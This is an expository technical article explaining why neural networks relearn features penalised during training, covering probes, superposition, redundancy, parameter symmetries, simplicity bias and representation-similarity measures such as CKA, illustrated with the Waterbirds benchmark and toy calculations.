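# Why neural networks relearn features they were penalised for using, and what feature redundancy has to do with it

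## What it means to reject a feature, and for it to come back

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set from examples during training. In the process, the network learns to represent properties of its inputs, or features, such as whether a photograph shows water or whether a sentence is rude. Developers sometimes change the training to discourage the network from using one of these features. Often the network then learns nearly the same feature in a slightly different form and uses that instead.

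*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a language model trained on arithmetic worked out in pirate-speak. The model learns both. Its developers could block the part of each weight update that corresponds to talking like a pirate, but according to the essay this fails, because the data still favour pirate talk and the model learns to express it in another way. Goodfire also claims that some less direct methods have held up under long training, so a rejected feature does not always come back.

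Developers usually reject a feature because it is a spurious cue, a property that goes along with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray, so a network meant to detect collapsed lungs can learn to detect drains. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained such a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with the disease had a drain and nobody else did. In the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain, it was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data. Developers may also reject features that encode protected attributes. A firm that screens résumés by machine, for instance, may not want an applicant's gender to affect the score.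 Chatbot developers want fewer toxic answers and less flattery. They would also like models to lose some hazardous knowledge altogether, such as how to make a weapon. Trying to remove knowledge from a trained model without training a replacement from scratch is called unlearning.

These aims have different requirements. Fel and colleagues distinguish between relying on a concept and expressing it. A résumé screener may represent gender internally as long as its score does not depend on it, and a chatbot has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them. So a feature that is still readable inside the network after a penalty is not necessarily a failure, though it comes much closer to being one when the feature is hazardous knowledge.

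### Activations, features and directions

In the Waterbirds benchmark, for example, image classifiers sort pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Most landbirds appear over land and most waterbirds over water, which makes the background a spurious cue. Fel and colleagues built a harder version with 2,066 training pictures in which the background always matches the type of bird.

The network processes a picture in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations, which are the layer's representation of the picture. In this experiment the final representation has 384 numbers. A feature is a property of the input, such as "has a water background", that the network represents and can use.

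Many features correspond to directions. The 384 activations are the coordinates of a point in a 384-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. Multiplying the point's coordinates by the vector's entries and adding up the products gives a single number, the projection, which may track a feature. Fel and colleagues found the background direction by placing each of 64 birds on both land and water backgrounds, subtracting the land activations from the water activations, and averaging the differences. Both pictures show the same bird, so the difference mostly reflects the background. The direction v is this average difference scaled to length one.

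The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store features as directions. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single direction is often a good approximation of a feature but sometimes a poor one, and when it is poor, penalising that direction is a poor way to penalise the feature.

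### How a penalty enters training

The task loss measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. Each step calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the list of these rates is the gradient), then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure doesn't distinguish good reasons for an answer from bad ones. In the harsh version of Waterbirds, the background predicts the label as well as the bird does, and the ordinary classifier scored 51.6% on its worst combination of bird and background.

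A direct penalty is an extra term in the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × (use of the feature)

The penalty coefficient λ (lambda) sets how much task performance can be lost in exchange for reducing the network's use of the feature. There is no penalty when λ is zero, and the network may still use the feature to some extent at any finite value.

We also need a formula for "use". The simplest one that Fel and colleagues tried takes the rate at which the network's score for a class changes as the activations move along v, squares it, and averages the result over the training pictures. If the score is linear in the activations z, so that s(z) = w·z + b, the rate of change is w·v and the penalty is (w·v)², which is zero exactly when w is perpendicular to v.

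The formula contains only the direction v. If the earlier layers start to write the background along a new direction u, and w·u is not zero, the score depends on the background again while the penalty stays at zero. Fel and colleagues saw the background direction drift in this way when they held v fixed. The fixed penalty still improved accuracy on the worst group, so the drift only partly undid its effect. Recomputing v at regular intervals let the penalty follow the background direction as it changed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. Training against a fixed detector of harmfulness left much of the harmful behaviour in place, while training against a continually updated detector reduced it substantially.

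### Projection, ablation and erasure

A penalty discourages the network from using a feature, whereas a projection removes a direction completely. Partway through the network, a fixed step replaces each representation z with z − (z·v)v, where v is a unit vector along the unwanted direction, so the later layers receive nothing along v. The pirate example applies the same operation to the gradient, which removes each update's component along the unwanted direction. Training continues in both versions, and the weights can adapt to work around the projection.

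Ablation means switching off a neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) or a direction to see what changes. Researchers usually set its output to zero or to its average value. They use ablation to measure what a component does as often as to remove it. If switching off a neuron leaves the bird score unchanged, the score did not depend on that neuron alone.

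Concept erasure, in its basic form, edits a network's representations without changing the network itself, so that a given class of predictors can no longer read a concept from them. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) finds a direction that predicts the concept, projects it out, fits a new predictor to what is left, and repeats. LEACE uses a closed-form formula to prevent every linear predictor from reading the concept, while changing the representations as little as possible. Neither method is guaranteed to stop more flexible predictors or to leave other features intact. When Fel and colleagues trained the Waterbirds classifier with LEACE applied at an intermediate layer, a nonlinear predictor could still read the background there almost perfectly. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) worked with small networks whose features they knew exactly, and found that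 erasing one feature with LEACE also damaged another that lay along the same axis.

### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether a feature can be read from them. The term comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which used linear probes that did not affect the network's training. For Waterbirds, a probe would take the 384 activations and predict "water" or "land".

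The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, makes this point about probing in general, since activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Testing whether the network uses a feature requires intervening on the feature and observing the output.

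Low scores are harder to interpret than they look, because of the way networks pack features together.

### Superposition and redundancy

Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which one number, h, holds two independent features. In an image classifier, a water background might raise h by one and a snowy background might lower it by one. If only one is present, the sign of h shows which. If both are present, they cancel and h is zero, the same value it has when neither is present.

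This seldom happens when the features are rare. If each occurs in one picture in ten, a reader that takes positive values of h as water and negative values as snow accounts for about 89% of the variance in each feature. The best linear reader accounts for only 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore return a mediocre score on a feature that another reader would recover almost perfectly.

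Overlap also means that rejecting one feature can damage another. If snow and water share an axis, deleting it to remove snow also removes water. In the small networks of Samanta and colleagues, removing one feature's direction more than doubled the error on the feature that shared its axis.

Redundancy means that the same information can be read from several units, directions or layers, so losing one of them removes little information. Colour, ripples, reflections and reeds can all indicate water in a photograph, and a network may respond to all of them. Part of the redundancy is therefore in the pictures before training, and results in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) indicate that training does not completely remove it.

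One way to measure redundancy is to mask part of a representation and check how much of a feature survives. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) masked 10%, 50% and 90% of the activations and found complex features less redundant than simple ones. *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2023) found more redundant features in larger networks, and *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found markedly less redundancy in layers with fewer dimensions. If these findings carry over to networks penalised for using a feature, simple cues in wide layers, which seem to include the background in Waterbirds, should be the hardest to remove by acting on one direction.

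### Kept, moved or relearned

Suppose a penalty appears to have stopped a classifier from using image backgrounds, but after further training the classifier uses them again. The network may have kept the feature all along, with only its effect on the output suppressed. The feature may have moved to other directions or units. Or the network may have lost the feature and relearned it from the later training images. These cases need different remedies. For instance, a penalty that follows the feature can deal with movement, but once the penalty has ended, it can't prevent the network from relearning the feature from new data.

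| | Original probe, straight after the penalty | Fresh probes, straight after the penalty | During later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Still works | Work in the same place | Use can resume almost at once |
| Moved | Fails or weakens | Work on other directions, units or layers | Use can resume almost at once |
| Relearned | Fails | Fail everywhere | Returns at about the pace of a network that never had the feature |

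The timing of the fresh probes matters, since any training between the penalty and the test is a chance to relearn.

Samanta and colleagues give a clear example of a feature that stays in a network after its use is penalised. They trained small networks to compress 16 inputs into four numbers and reconstruct them, then penalised the output for one input while holding the compression step fixed. The AUROC of that output fell from 0.853 to 0.504, about chance. Because the compression step could not change, the four numbers still held the information, and a probe on them scored 0.867. Restoring a single weight, the output's bias, brought the output's AUROC back to 0.820.

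Showing that a feature has moved is harder. The failure of the old probe is weak evidence, because representations shift whenever training continues. Probes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Fel and colleagues therefore check in stages: the original probe, a refitted linear probe, a refitted nonlinear one, a probe at another layer, and finally a separate model that examines the input or output. Redundancy complicates this, because a new probe may find the background along directions that already carried it before the penalty began. In that case the network has kept a spare copy, and only a measurement from before the penalty can distinguish that copy from a feature that moved.

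Relearning is the hardest of the three to prove because it requires showing that the feature was gone. When Samanta and colleagues also trained the compression step, a linear probe's score dropped to 0.511, but a more flexible probe based on decision trees still reached 0.722. Adding a little noise lowered the flexible probe's score to 0.502, so the remaining trace of the feature was faint.

Even a probe score above 0.5 needs a baseline, because an untrained network passes on some of what is in a picture, and a probe can often read a feature that the network never learned. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on pictures in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. After training, shape was harder to read from some layers than from the same layers of an untrained copy. A fair test compares the penalised network with one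 that never learned the feature, on both the probe's score straight after the penalty and how quickly each network learns the feature from the same later data. If the penalised network is clearly faster, something probably survived the penalty that the probes missed.

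## Theory: why a small change is enough to satisfy a penalty

A direct penalty acts on one direction, unit or detector, while the task loss depends only on the network's output. If the network can produce the same output with less of what is penalised, doing so lowers the total loss. The change required can be small, and is usually smaller than the change needed to learn another way of doing the task.

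### Spare copies of a feature

Suppose two units in a Waterbirds classifier carry the same feature. Each outputs 1 when the background is water and 0 otherwise. To fit the training pictures, the waterbird score has to rise by 1 when the background is water. The next layer multiplies the two units by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so any pair with w₁ + w₂ = 1 will do. Weight decay, a mild penalty on the sum of the squared weights that developers routinely add, decides between the pairs. If the developers now add a direct penalty λw₁² on the first unit, training minimises

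(1 + λ)w₁² + w₂², subject to w₁ + w₂ = 1.

At the minimum, moving a little weight from one unit to the other can't lower the cost, so the cost must change at the same rate in both weights: 2(1 + λ)w₁ = 2w₂. Combining this with w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives

w₁ = 1/(2 + λ) and w₂ = (1 + λ)/(2 + λ).

Without the direct penalty, both weights are 0.5. At λ = 8, they are 0.1 and 0.9. This change reduces the penalised quantity, w₁², by 96%, from 0.25 to 0.01, without changing the output on any picture.

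More copies make the change smaller. With n copies and a penalty on one of them, the same calculation gives w₁ = 1/(1 + (n − 1)(1 + λ)), and each of the other weights is 1 + λ times as large. The table shows the result for λ = 8.

| Copies | Weight on the penalised copy | Weight on each other copy | Lowest cost without the direct penalty | Lowest cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 9 |
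| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

With ten copies of a feature, the weight on each of the nine unpenalised copies only has to rise from 0.100 to about 0.110. Increasing λ further has little effect, because even an infinite λ raises the total penalty only to 0.111. With a single copy, the total penalty is 1 + λ, which grows without limit as λ increases.

Real units are seldom exact copies. A second water detector may respond more to reflections than to colour, for example, so when the weight moves to it, the network uses a slightly different feature. *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that the number of near-copies depends on the activation function (the nonlinear step applied to each unit) as well as the size of the network.

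### Perpendicular directions that respond alike

A stricter rule would require any new version of the feature to be perpendicular to the old direction. In a layer with 1,002 activations, let the old direction v have two entries of 1 and 1,000 entries of 0.05. Let w have the same two entries of 1, and −0.04 in the other 1,000 places. Their dot product is

1 + 1 + 1,000 × 0.05 × (−0.04) = 2 − 2 = 0,

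so the two are exactly perpendicular. But if an input is confined to the first two coordinates, with values a and b there and zeros elsewhere, both directions return a + b. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, suggested this loophole as one reason why networks barred from using earlier directions turned out no more varied than ordinary retrained ones. The small entries of v do have to be non-zero. If they were all 0, nothing in those positions could cancel the 2.

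Gradient descent can arrive at this w directly, although it looks contrived. Suppose the background appears only in the first two activations, and equally in both. The ordinary gradient then points along (1, 1, 0, …, 0). Removing its component along v, as in the pirate example, leaves (0.556, 0.556, −0.022, …, −0.022), which is 0.556 times w. The rule's only effect is to slow the learning of the background to 56% of its former pace.

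Projecting v out of the activations fails for the same reason. The projection changes a picture's activations from (1, 1, 0, …, 0) to (0.556, 0.556, −0.022, …, −0.022). The first two entries now contribute 1.11 to the dot product with w, and the other thousand contribute 0.89. The total is 2, exactly as it was before the projection.

Avoiding v requires larger weights, and how much larger depends on the angle between v and the feature's direction. If the cosine of that angle is ρ, a reader perpendicular to v needs weights at least 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as large as an unrestricted reader's. In the example, ρ is 0.67 and the factor is 1.34. At ρ = 0.99 the factor is about 7, and at ρ = 1 no such reader exists. Samanta and colleagues prove the same bound for a linear edit that must delete one feature's direction and leave another's intact.

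The example also depends on the other thousand coordinates varying much less than the first two. If they vary independently by a tenth as much, the responses of v and w have a correlation of 0.98, but if all 1,002 vary equally, the correlation is zero. The dot product weights every coordinate equally, whereas real activations may vary much more in some directions than in others. A rule that required the two responses to be uncorrelated over the training pictures, rather than the directions to be perpendicular, would exclude w in the case where the correlation is 0.98.

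### Why wide layers make this easy

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, positive or negative. If we rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a unit vector in the other direction. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to one. Because the direction is random, each square has the same average, 1/d, so a typical coordinate has size of about 1/√d.

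For the 384 activations of the Waterbirds classifier, the typical cosine is about 0.05, or an angle of about 87 degrees. Making such a direction exactly perpendicular to v typically shortens it by about 0.1%. Whole weight matrices are typically even closer to perpendicular. A 384-by-384 matrix written as one long list has 147,456 entries, and the typical cosine between two such lists is 0.0026. Requiring two matrices to be perpendicular in this sense therefore excludes almost nothing, as Yunis found when trying such a rule.

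Most of these directions carry no useful information about the background, so a wide layer isn't enough by itself. The data must also lead the layer to represent the feature along more than one direction, or along one that differs somewhat from v. Then the network needs only a small change to use a version of the feature that is perpendicular to v.

### Changing the directions without changing the function

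Some changes to a network's parameters alter its internal directions without changing its output on any input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey these changes, which they call parameter space symmetries, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

The simplest is a permutation. Swap two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the short proof for a network W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, its transpose Pᵀ restores the order, and

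W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first step works because reordering the units before applying σ to each gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. If unit 17 represented the background and the swap moves that feature to unit 42, a penalty on unit 17 no longer applies to it.

Where there is no nonlinear function between two layers, the freedom is much greater. Take any invertible matrix g, apply it after the first layer, and undo it in the second:

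(W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

A feature that lay along v now lies along gv. If g rotates v by 90 degrees, a probe fitted to v no longer works, but every output is unchanged.

A nonlinear function between the layers removes most of this freedom. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, still allows permuting the units, or multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep more freedom. An attention head compares two lists of numbers, called a query and a key, by taking their dot product. Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible matrix can transform the queries if a matching one transforms the keys, so the directions inside this comparison are largely arbitrary.

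Rescaling can shrink the squared-gradient penalty from the previous section, (w·v)², where w holds the weights of the score, without changing the score on any picture. Suppose v picks out a single ReLU unit. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten reduces the penalty to a hundredth. Recomputing v doesn't restore the penalty, because the formula always scales v to length one. Weight decay discourages this rescaling because it penalises the larger incoming weights, but how strongly depends on how the developers set the two penalties.

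*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that if a quantity changes under a function-preserving transformation, it describes the particular weights and not the function the network has learned. The direction that carries a feature changes under such transformations, so it describes the weights.

However, the network often has to keep the feature itself. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of symmetries affects the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Every feature essential to the function stays on at least one unit, though in a ReLU network it may appear as its mirror image. These symmetries can therefore move, copy or shrink a background feature that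 the function needs, but can't remove it. The proof covers only the symmetries the paper lists, and other networks may compute the same function in other ways.

Theiss and colleagues also show that the range of possible internal arrangements grows with layer width, up to a limit. Under certain conditions, choosing the network with the smallest weights can remove this freedom, and each feature's share of the representation then matches its contribution to the output. Weight decay has a similar effect in the two-copy example, where it splits the weight equally between the copies. But a direct penalty on one copy changes which arrangement has the lowest total loss, and the weight moves to the other copy.

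### Why training returns to the same feature

Symmetries show that an equivalent network exists, but not that training will find it. A permuted network may be far away in weight space, and gradient descent moves in small steps. There are still three reasons to expect gradient descent to find some version of the old feature.

Using the feature still lowers the task loss. In the two-copy example, suppose the penalty has cut w₁ to 0.1 and holds it there, while w₂ is still 0.5. The score rises by only 0.6 on water backgrounds, which leaves an error of 0.4. Unit 2 is active on exactly the pictures where the score is too low, so gradient descent increases w₂. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, w₂ goes from 0.5 to 0.54, then to 0.576, and approaches 0.9.

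The feature is also likely to be the easiest one to extract. Networks tend to learn the simplest features that solve a task and neglect more complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *What shapes feature representations?* found that when two features both predicted the label, networks relied more on colour than shape, and more on shape than texture. A linear probe could also read colour most easily from an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture. In a separate experiment on lists of 32 zeros and ones, networks relied more on a feature that one linear layer could extract than on one that needed several layers, even though the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one 90%.

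Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that if a straight boundary on one input coordinate separates the two classes, training ends with a network that depends only on that coordinate, however many others could separate the classes with a more complicated boundary. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, inputs that are independent within each class, and training that converges. It also assumes that only one coordinate is this easy, so it explains why a network comes to rely on an easy feature better than it explains what happens when that feature has several copies.

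One mechanism behind simplicity bias is gradient starvation, in which learning one feature leaves little gradient for learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In a common loss for two-class problems, a training example contributes log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is large when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The gradient from that example is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5. Once the background alone brings a picture to a margin of 5, this factor is about 75 times smaller than at m = 0, so the picture contributes much less to learning anything about the bird.

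*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the effect formally. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the data, and zⱼ* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0, meaning that strengthening i reduces the network's final response to j. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength affect some of the same training examples. The proof treats the network as a linear function of its weights, which is a good approximation only for some very wide networks. The paper also reports an experiment in which an ordinary network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network learned to use only their horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change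 this.

A penalty on the easy feature reduces the starvation, because the error returns and other features can grow to reduce it. Suppose that two copies of the background have strength 1 and the bird's shape has strength 0.2, and that all three predict the label perfectly. With a linear output, squared error as the loss and weights that start at zero, each weight grows in proportion to the strength of its feature. A feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its strength, so the contributions are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.04. Each copy of the background supplies 49% of the output and the bird's shape supplies 2%. If the developers block one copy and train again from zero, the other copy supplies 96% and the bird's shape 4%. In this simple model, nearly all of the lost contribution goes to the nearest substitute, because it is as easy to learn as the original.

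The third reason is that gradient descent tends to settle near where it starts. In the lazy regime, the weights of a very wide network barely leave their starting values, and the network fits the data by slightly adjusting features it already has. This describes practical networks only partly, because they do learn new features. Even so, in *What shapes feature representations?*, networks trained to recognise one property of a picture had representations closer to those of untrained networks than to those of networks trained on another property. Yunis cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) stayed in the same low-loss region. A network that already has ten copies of a feature therefore starts close to a solution that uses nine of them.

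This last reason doesn't apply to a network trained from new random weights, which has no old solution nearby. Simplicity bias can still lead it to learn the same feature, but probably along different directions. Yunis found that the most important directions in a trained network's weights depend on both the starting weights and the data. A ban on the old network's directions may therefore miss the new network's version of the feature entirely.

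### When the argument fails

If only one unit carries the background, the network can't shift the weight to another copy, but it can make the weight smaller. Suppose it minimises (1 − w)² + λw², where the first term is the error and the second is the penalty. The best weight is 1/(1 + λ), or 0.11 at λ = 8, so the network uses the feature 89% less but doesn't delete it. In a similar calculation by Samanta and colleagues, the best response to the penalty is to shrink an output to 1/17 of its size, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. With an unpenalised second copy and no weight decay, the network can set w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which avoids the penalty without losing accuracy.

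If a penalty covers every copy of a feature, its effect depends on its form. When developers penalise each of n weights separately, with λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²), the total use of the feature settles at n/(n + λ). At λ = 8 this is 0.11 for one copy, 0.20 for two and 0.56 for ten, because splitting the same total across more weights makes the sum of their squares smaller. Penalising the square of the total, λ(w₁ + … + wₙ)², holds use at 0.11 however many copies there are. So it should work better to penalise the feature's whole effect on the output, for instance the change in the score when someone swaps the background, than to penalise each copy separately. If the penalty misses a copy, the network can still use the feature through it, just as a nonlinear reader can still use a feature after LEACE has been applied.

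A lack of spare capacity can also remove a feature. Features with overlapping directions disturb each other's readings, which Shi and colleagues call interference. Samanta and colleagues tested the effect in their small networks by suppressing one feature's output, then training only the other 15 outputs. The length of that feature's direction in the four-number layer fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated the training with the feature always absent from the inputs, so that it could not interfere, the length stayed at 0.2.

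The explanation is that the unwanted feature adds an error of (σ²/n)vᵀHv to the other outputs. Here v is the feature's direction, σ² is its variance, n is the number of outputs, and the matrix H records how strongly the other outputs depend on each direction. Training shrinks whatever part of v affects the other outputs. Any part that doesn't affect them adds no error, so it stays, and a wide layer is more likely to have room for such a part. The explanation assumes that the unwanted feature is independent of the others. A spurious cue is correlated with the right answer, so it isn't independent, and it may help the other outputs as well as disturb them.

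Finally, the feature may not return if the task doesn't need it. If a classifier already gets every training picture confidently right from the bird, gradient starvation helps the developers, since there is little error left for the background to reduce. *What shapes feature representations?* found that networks trained to recognise one property of a picture partly suppressed the others, so that a probe read them less accurately than from an untrained network, though still better than chance. The paper then varied how closely a second property matched the first. The networks generally suppressed the second property about as much as an irrelevant one until the match became very close, and at 90% a probe read it slightly better than from an untrained network. The match in the harsh version of Waterbirds is closer still, at 100%.

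## How researchers decide that two features are the same

Whether a returning feature counts as nearly the same depends on the measure, and common measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two networks. For example, a toy version of the Waterbirds classifier might have a hidden layer of two units and be given four pictures, one for each combination of bird and background. Unit 1 outputs 2 for a water background and −2 for land. Unit 2 outputs 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The network's score for "waterbird" is the output of unit 1, so the score depends only on the background.

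The table compares this network with five altered copies. In the first four, the next layer's weights compensate for the change, so the score stays the same on every picture. In the fifth, the hidden layer stays the same, but the score comes from unit 2.

| Change | Cosine between background directions | Average correlation of matched units | Linear CKA | AUROC of the old background probe | Rise in score when land becomes water |
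|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Rotate the activations by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Multiply unit 2 by ten | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 4 |
| Add a large unit with no effect on the score | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| Take the score from unit 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Cosine between directions

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. It doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, but it changes when units trade places. After the swap in the table, the background direction goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and so do the next layer's weights for the background. For both, the cosine between the vectors before and after the swap is 0, although no output has changed.

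The cosine is therefore useful only if the two networks share coordinates. A network and a copy of it from shortly before a penalty probably do, but two networks trained from different random weights don't, because unit 17 in one has no special relation to unit 17 in the other. In a wide layer, the directions for the same feature in two such networks would typically have a cosine near zero, as two random directions would.

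Even with shared coordinates, a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that a feature is new, since perpendicular directions can respond almost identically, as v and w did in the previous section. A high cosine is more informative because two random directions in a wide layer would almost never reach 0.5, although chance values that high are more likely if the activations vary mainly along a few directions.

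### Matching individual neurons

Another approach is to compare how units respond to the same inputs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four classifiers based on AlexNet, each starting from different random weights. All four correctly classified about 58.7% of the validation pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers then correlated each unit's responses in one network with those of every unit in the same layer of another.

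Researchers paired the units in two ways. In one, they matched each unit with its most highly correlated counterpart, even if several units shared it. In the other, they gave each unit its own partner and chose the pairs that maximised the total correlation. With shared partners allowed, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some units had almost exact counterparts and others did not.

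Requiring each unit to have its own partner made some pairs much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same group of features. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, the sixth unit ends up with an almost unrelated partner, even though it may not represent anything new.

The correlations between matched units stay the same if the units are reordered, or if a unit is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it. They change if a feature is spread across several units. In the toy network, rotating the activations by 45 degrees mixes background and bird in both units, and the best one-to-one pairs then have correlations of 0.89 and 0.45. Li and colleagues found evidence of such mixing in their networks, which shared small groups of features but divided them among units differently.

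Whether two features look the same also depends on the pictures used to compare them. In the harsh version of Waterbirds, the bird always matches the background, so a perfect bird unit and a perfect background unit have a correlation of 1 on the training pictures. To distinguish them, researchers need pictures in which the bird and the background don't match. Every other measure based on responses has the same problem.

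### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers without pairing their units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let X hold one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the other network's activations on the same inputs. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

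CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a unit in one network varies with a unit in the other.

In the toy network, XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After the two units trade places, YᵀX has the same 16 and 4 off the diagonal. The numerator of CKA is 16² + 4² = 272, and each factor in the denominator is √272, so CKA is 1.

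The same is true of any rotation. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each of which lists the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. If Y = XR and R is a rotation, then YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The rotation doesn't change how the layer arranges the inputs relative to each other, which is all that CKA compares. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number doesn't affect CKA either.

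Stretching unit 2 by a factor of ten lowers CKA to 0.28, even though the next layer can divide by ten and produce the same output. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a measure with this sensitivity. They proved that a measure which ignores every invertible linear change can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. They also tested how well different measures could match each layer of a network to the same layer of another network trained from different random weights. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several measures based on canonical correlation, an older method that ignores invertible linear changes.

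Matching whole layers is easier than detecting a change in one feature. If a layer represents ten independent features with equal variance, deleting one of them reduces CKA only to √0.9, or about 0.95. If the deleted feature has a tenth of the variance of the others, CKA is still 0.9994. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives the general result that the drop in CKA grows with the square of a small change, so halving the change cuts the drop to about a quarter. A high CKA after a penalty therefore doesn't rule out the complete removal of a minor feature.

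CKA can also be close to zero when a feature is intact. In the fourth row of the table, the copy has a third unit whose output is ten times as large as unit 1's and unrelated to both bird and background. The original two units haven't changed, but CKA is 0.01. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) point out this loophole in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. They had to avoid it to penalise similarity during training, so they instead measured how well a linear regression could predict the old network's activity from the new network's. In the toy example, that prediction is perfect, so their measure would detect the surviving copy.

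### How far to trust a CKA score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, produced a similar failure with real activations. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 pictures in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They moved some of these activations progressively further in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to almost zero, although the same linear classifier sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single picture's activations far enough also reduced CKA drastically.

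They then trained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Maximising the similarity between the first and last layers reduced accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.4%. In another run, they made the chart of similarities between layers look like a Christmas tree, again with little loss of accuracy.

Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA, since some of these changes may not occur in many applications. They advise using several measures and being especially careful when the training procedure is unknown or inconsistent. Comparing a penalised network with an ordinary one seems to need such care, because the penalty makes their training different.

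CKA scores can also be too high, particularly when researchers use few inputs. If the activations of two unrelated layers are independent random numbers with equal variance, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d) for d units and n inputs. Two such layers with 384 units each would score about 0.75 on 128 inputs and 0.16 on 2,066. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers this baseline but does not remove it.

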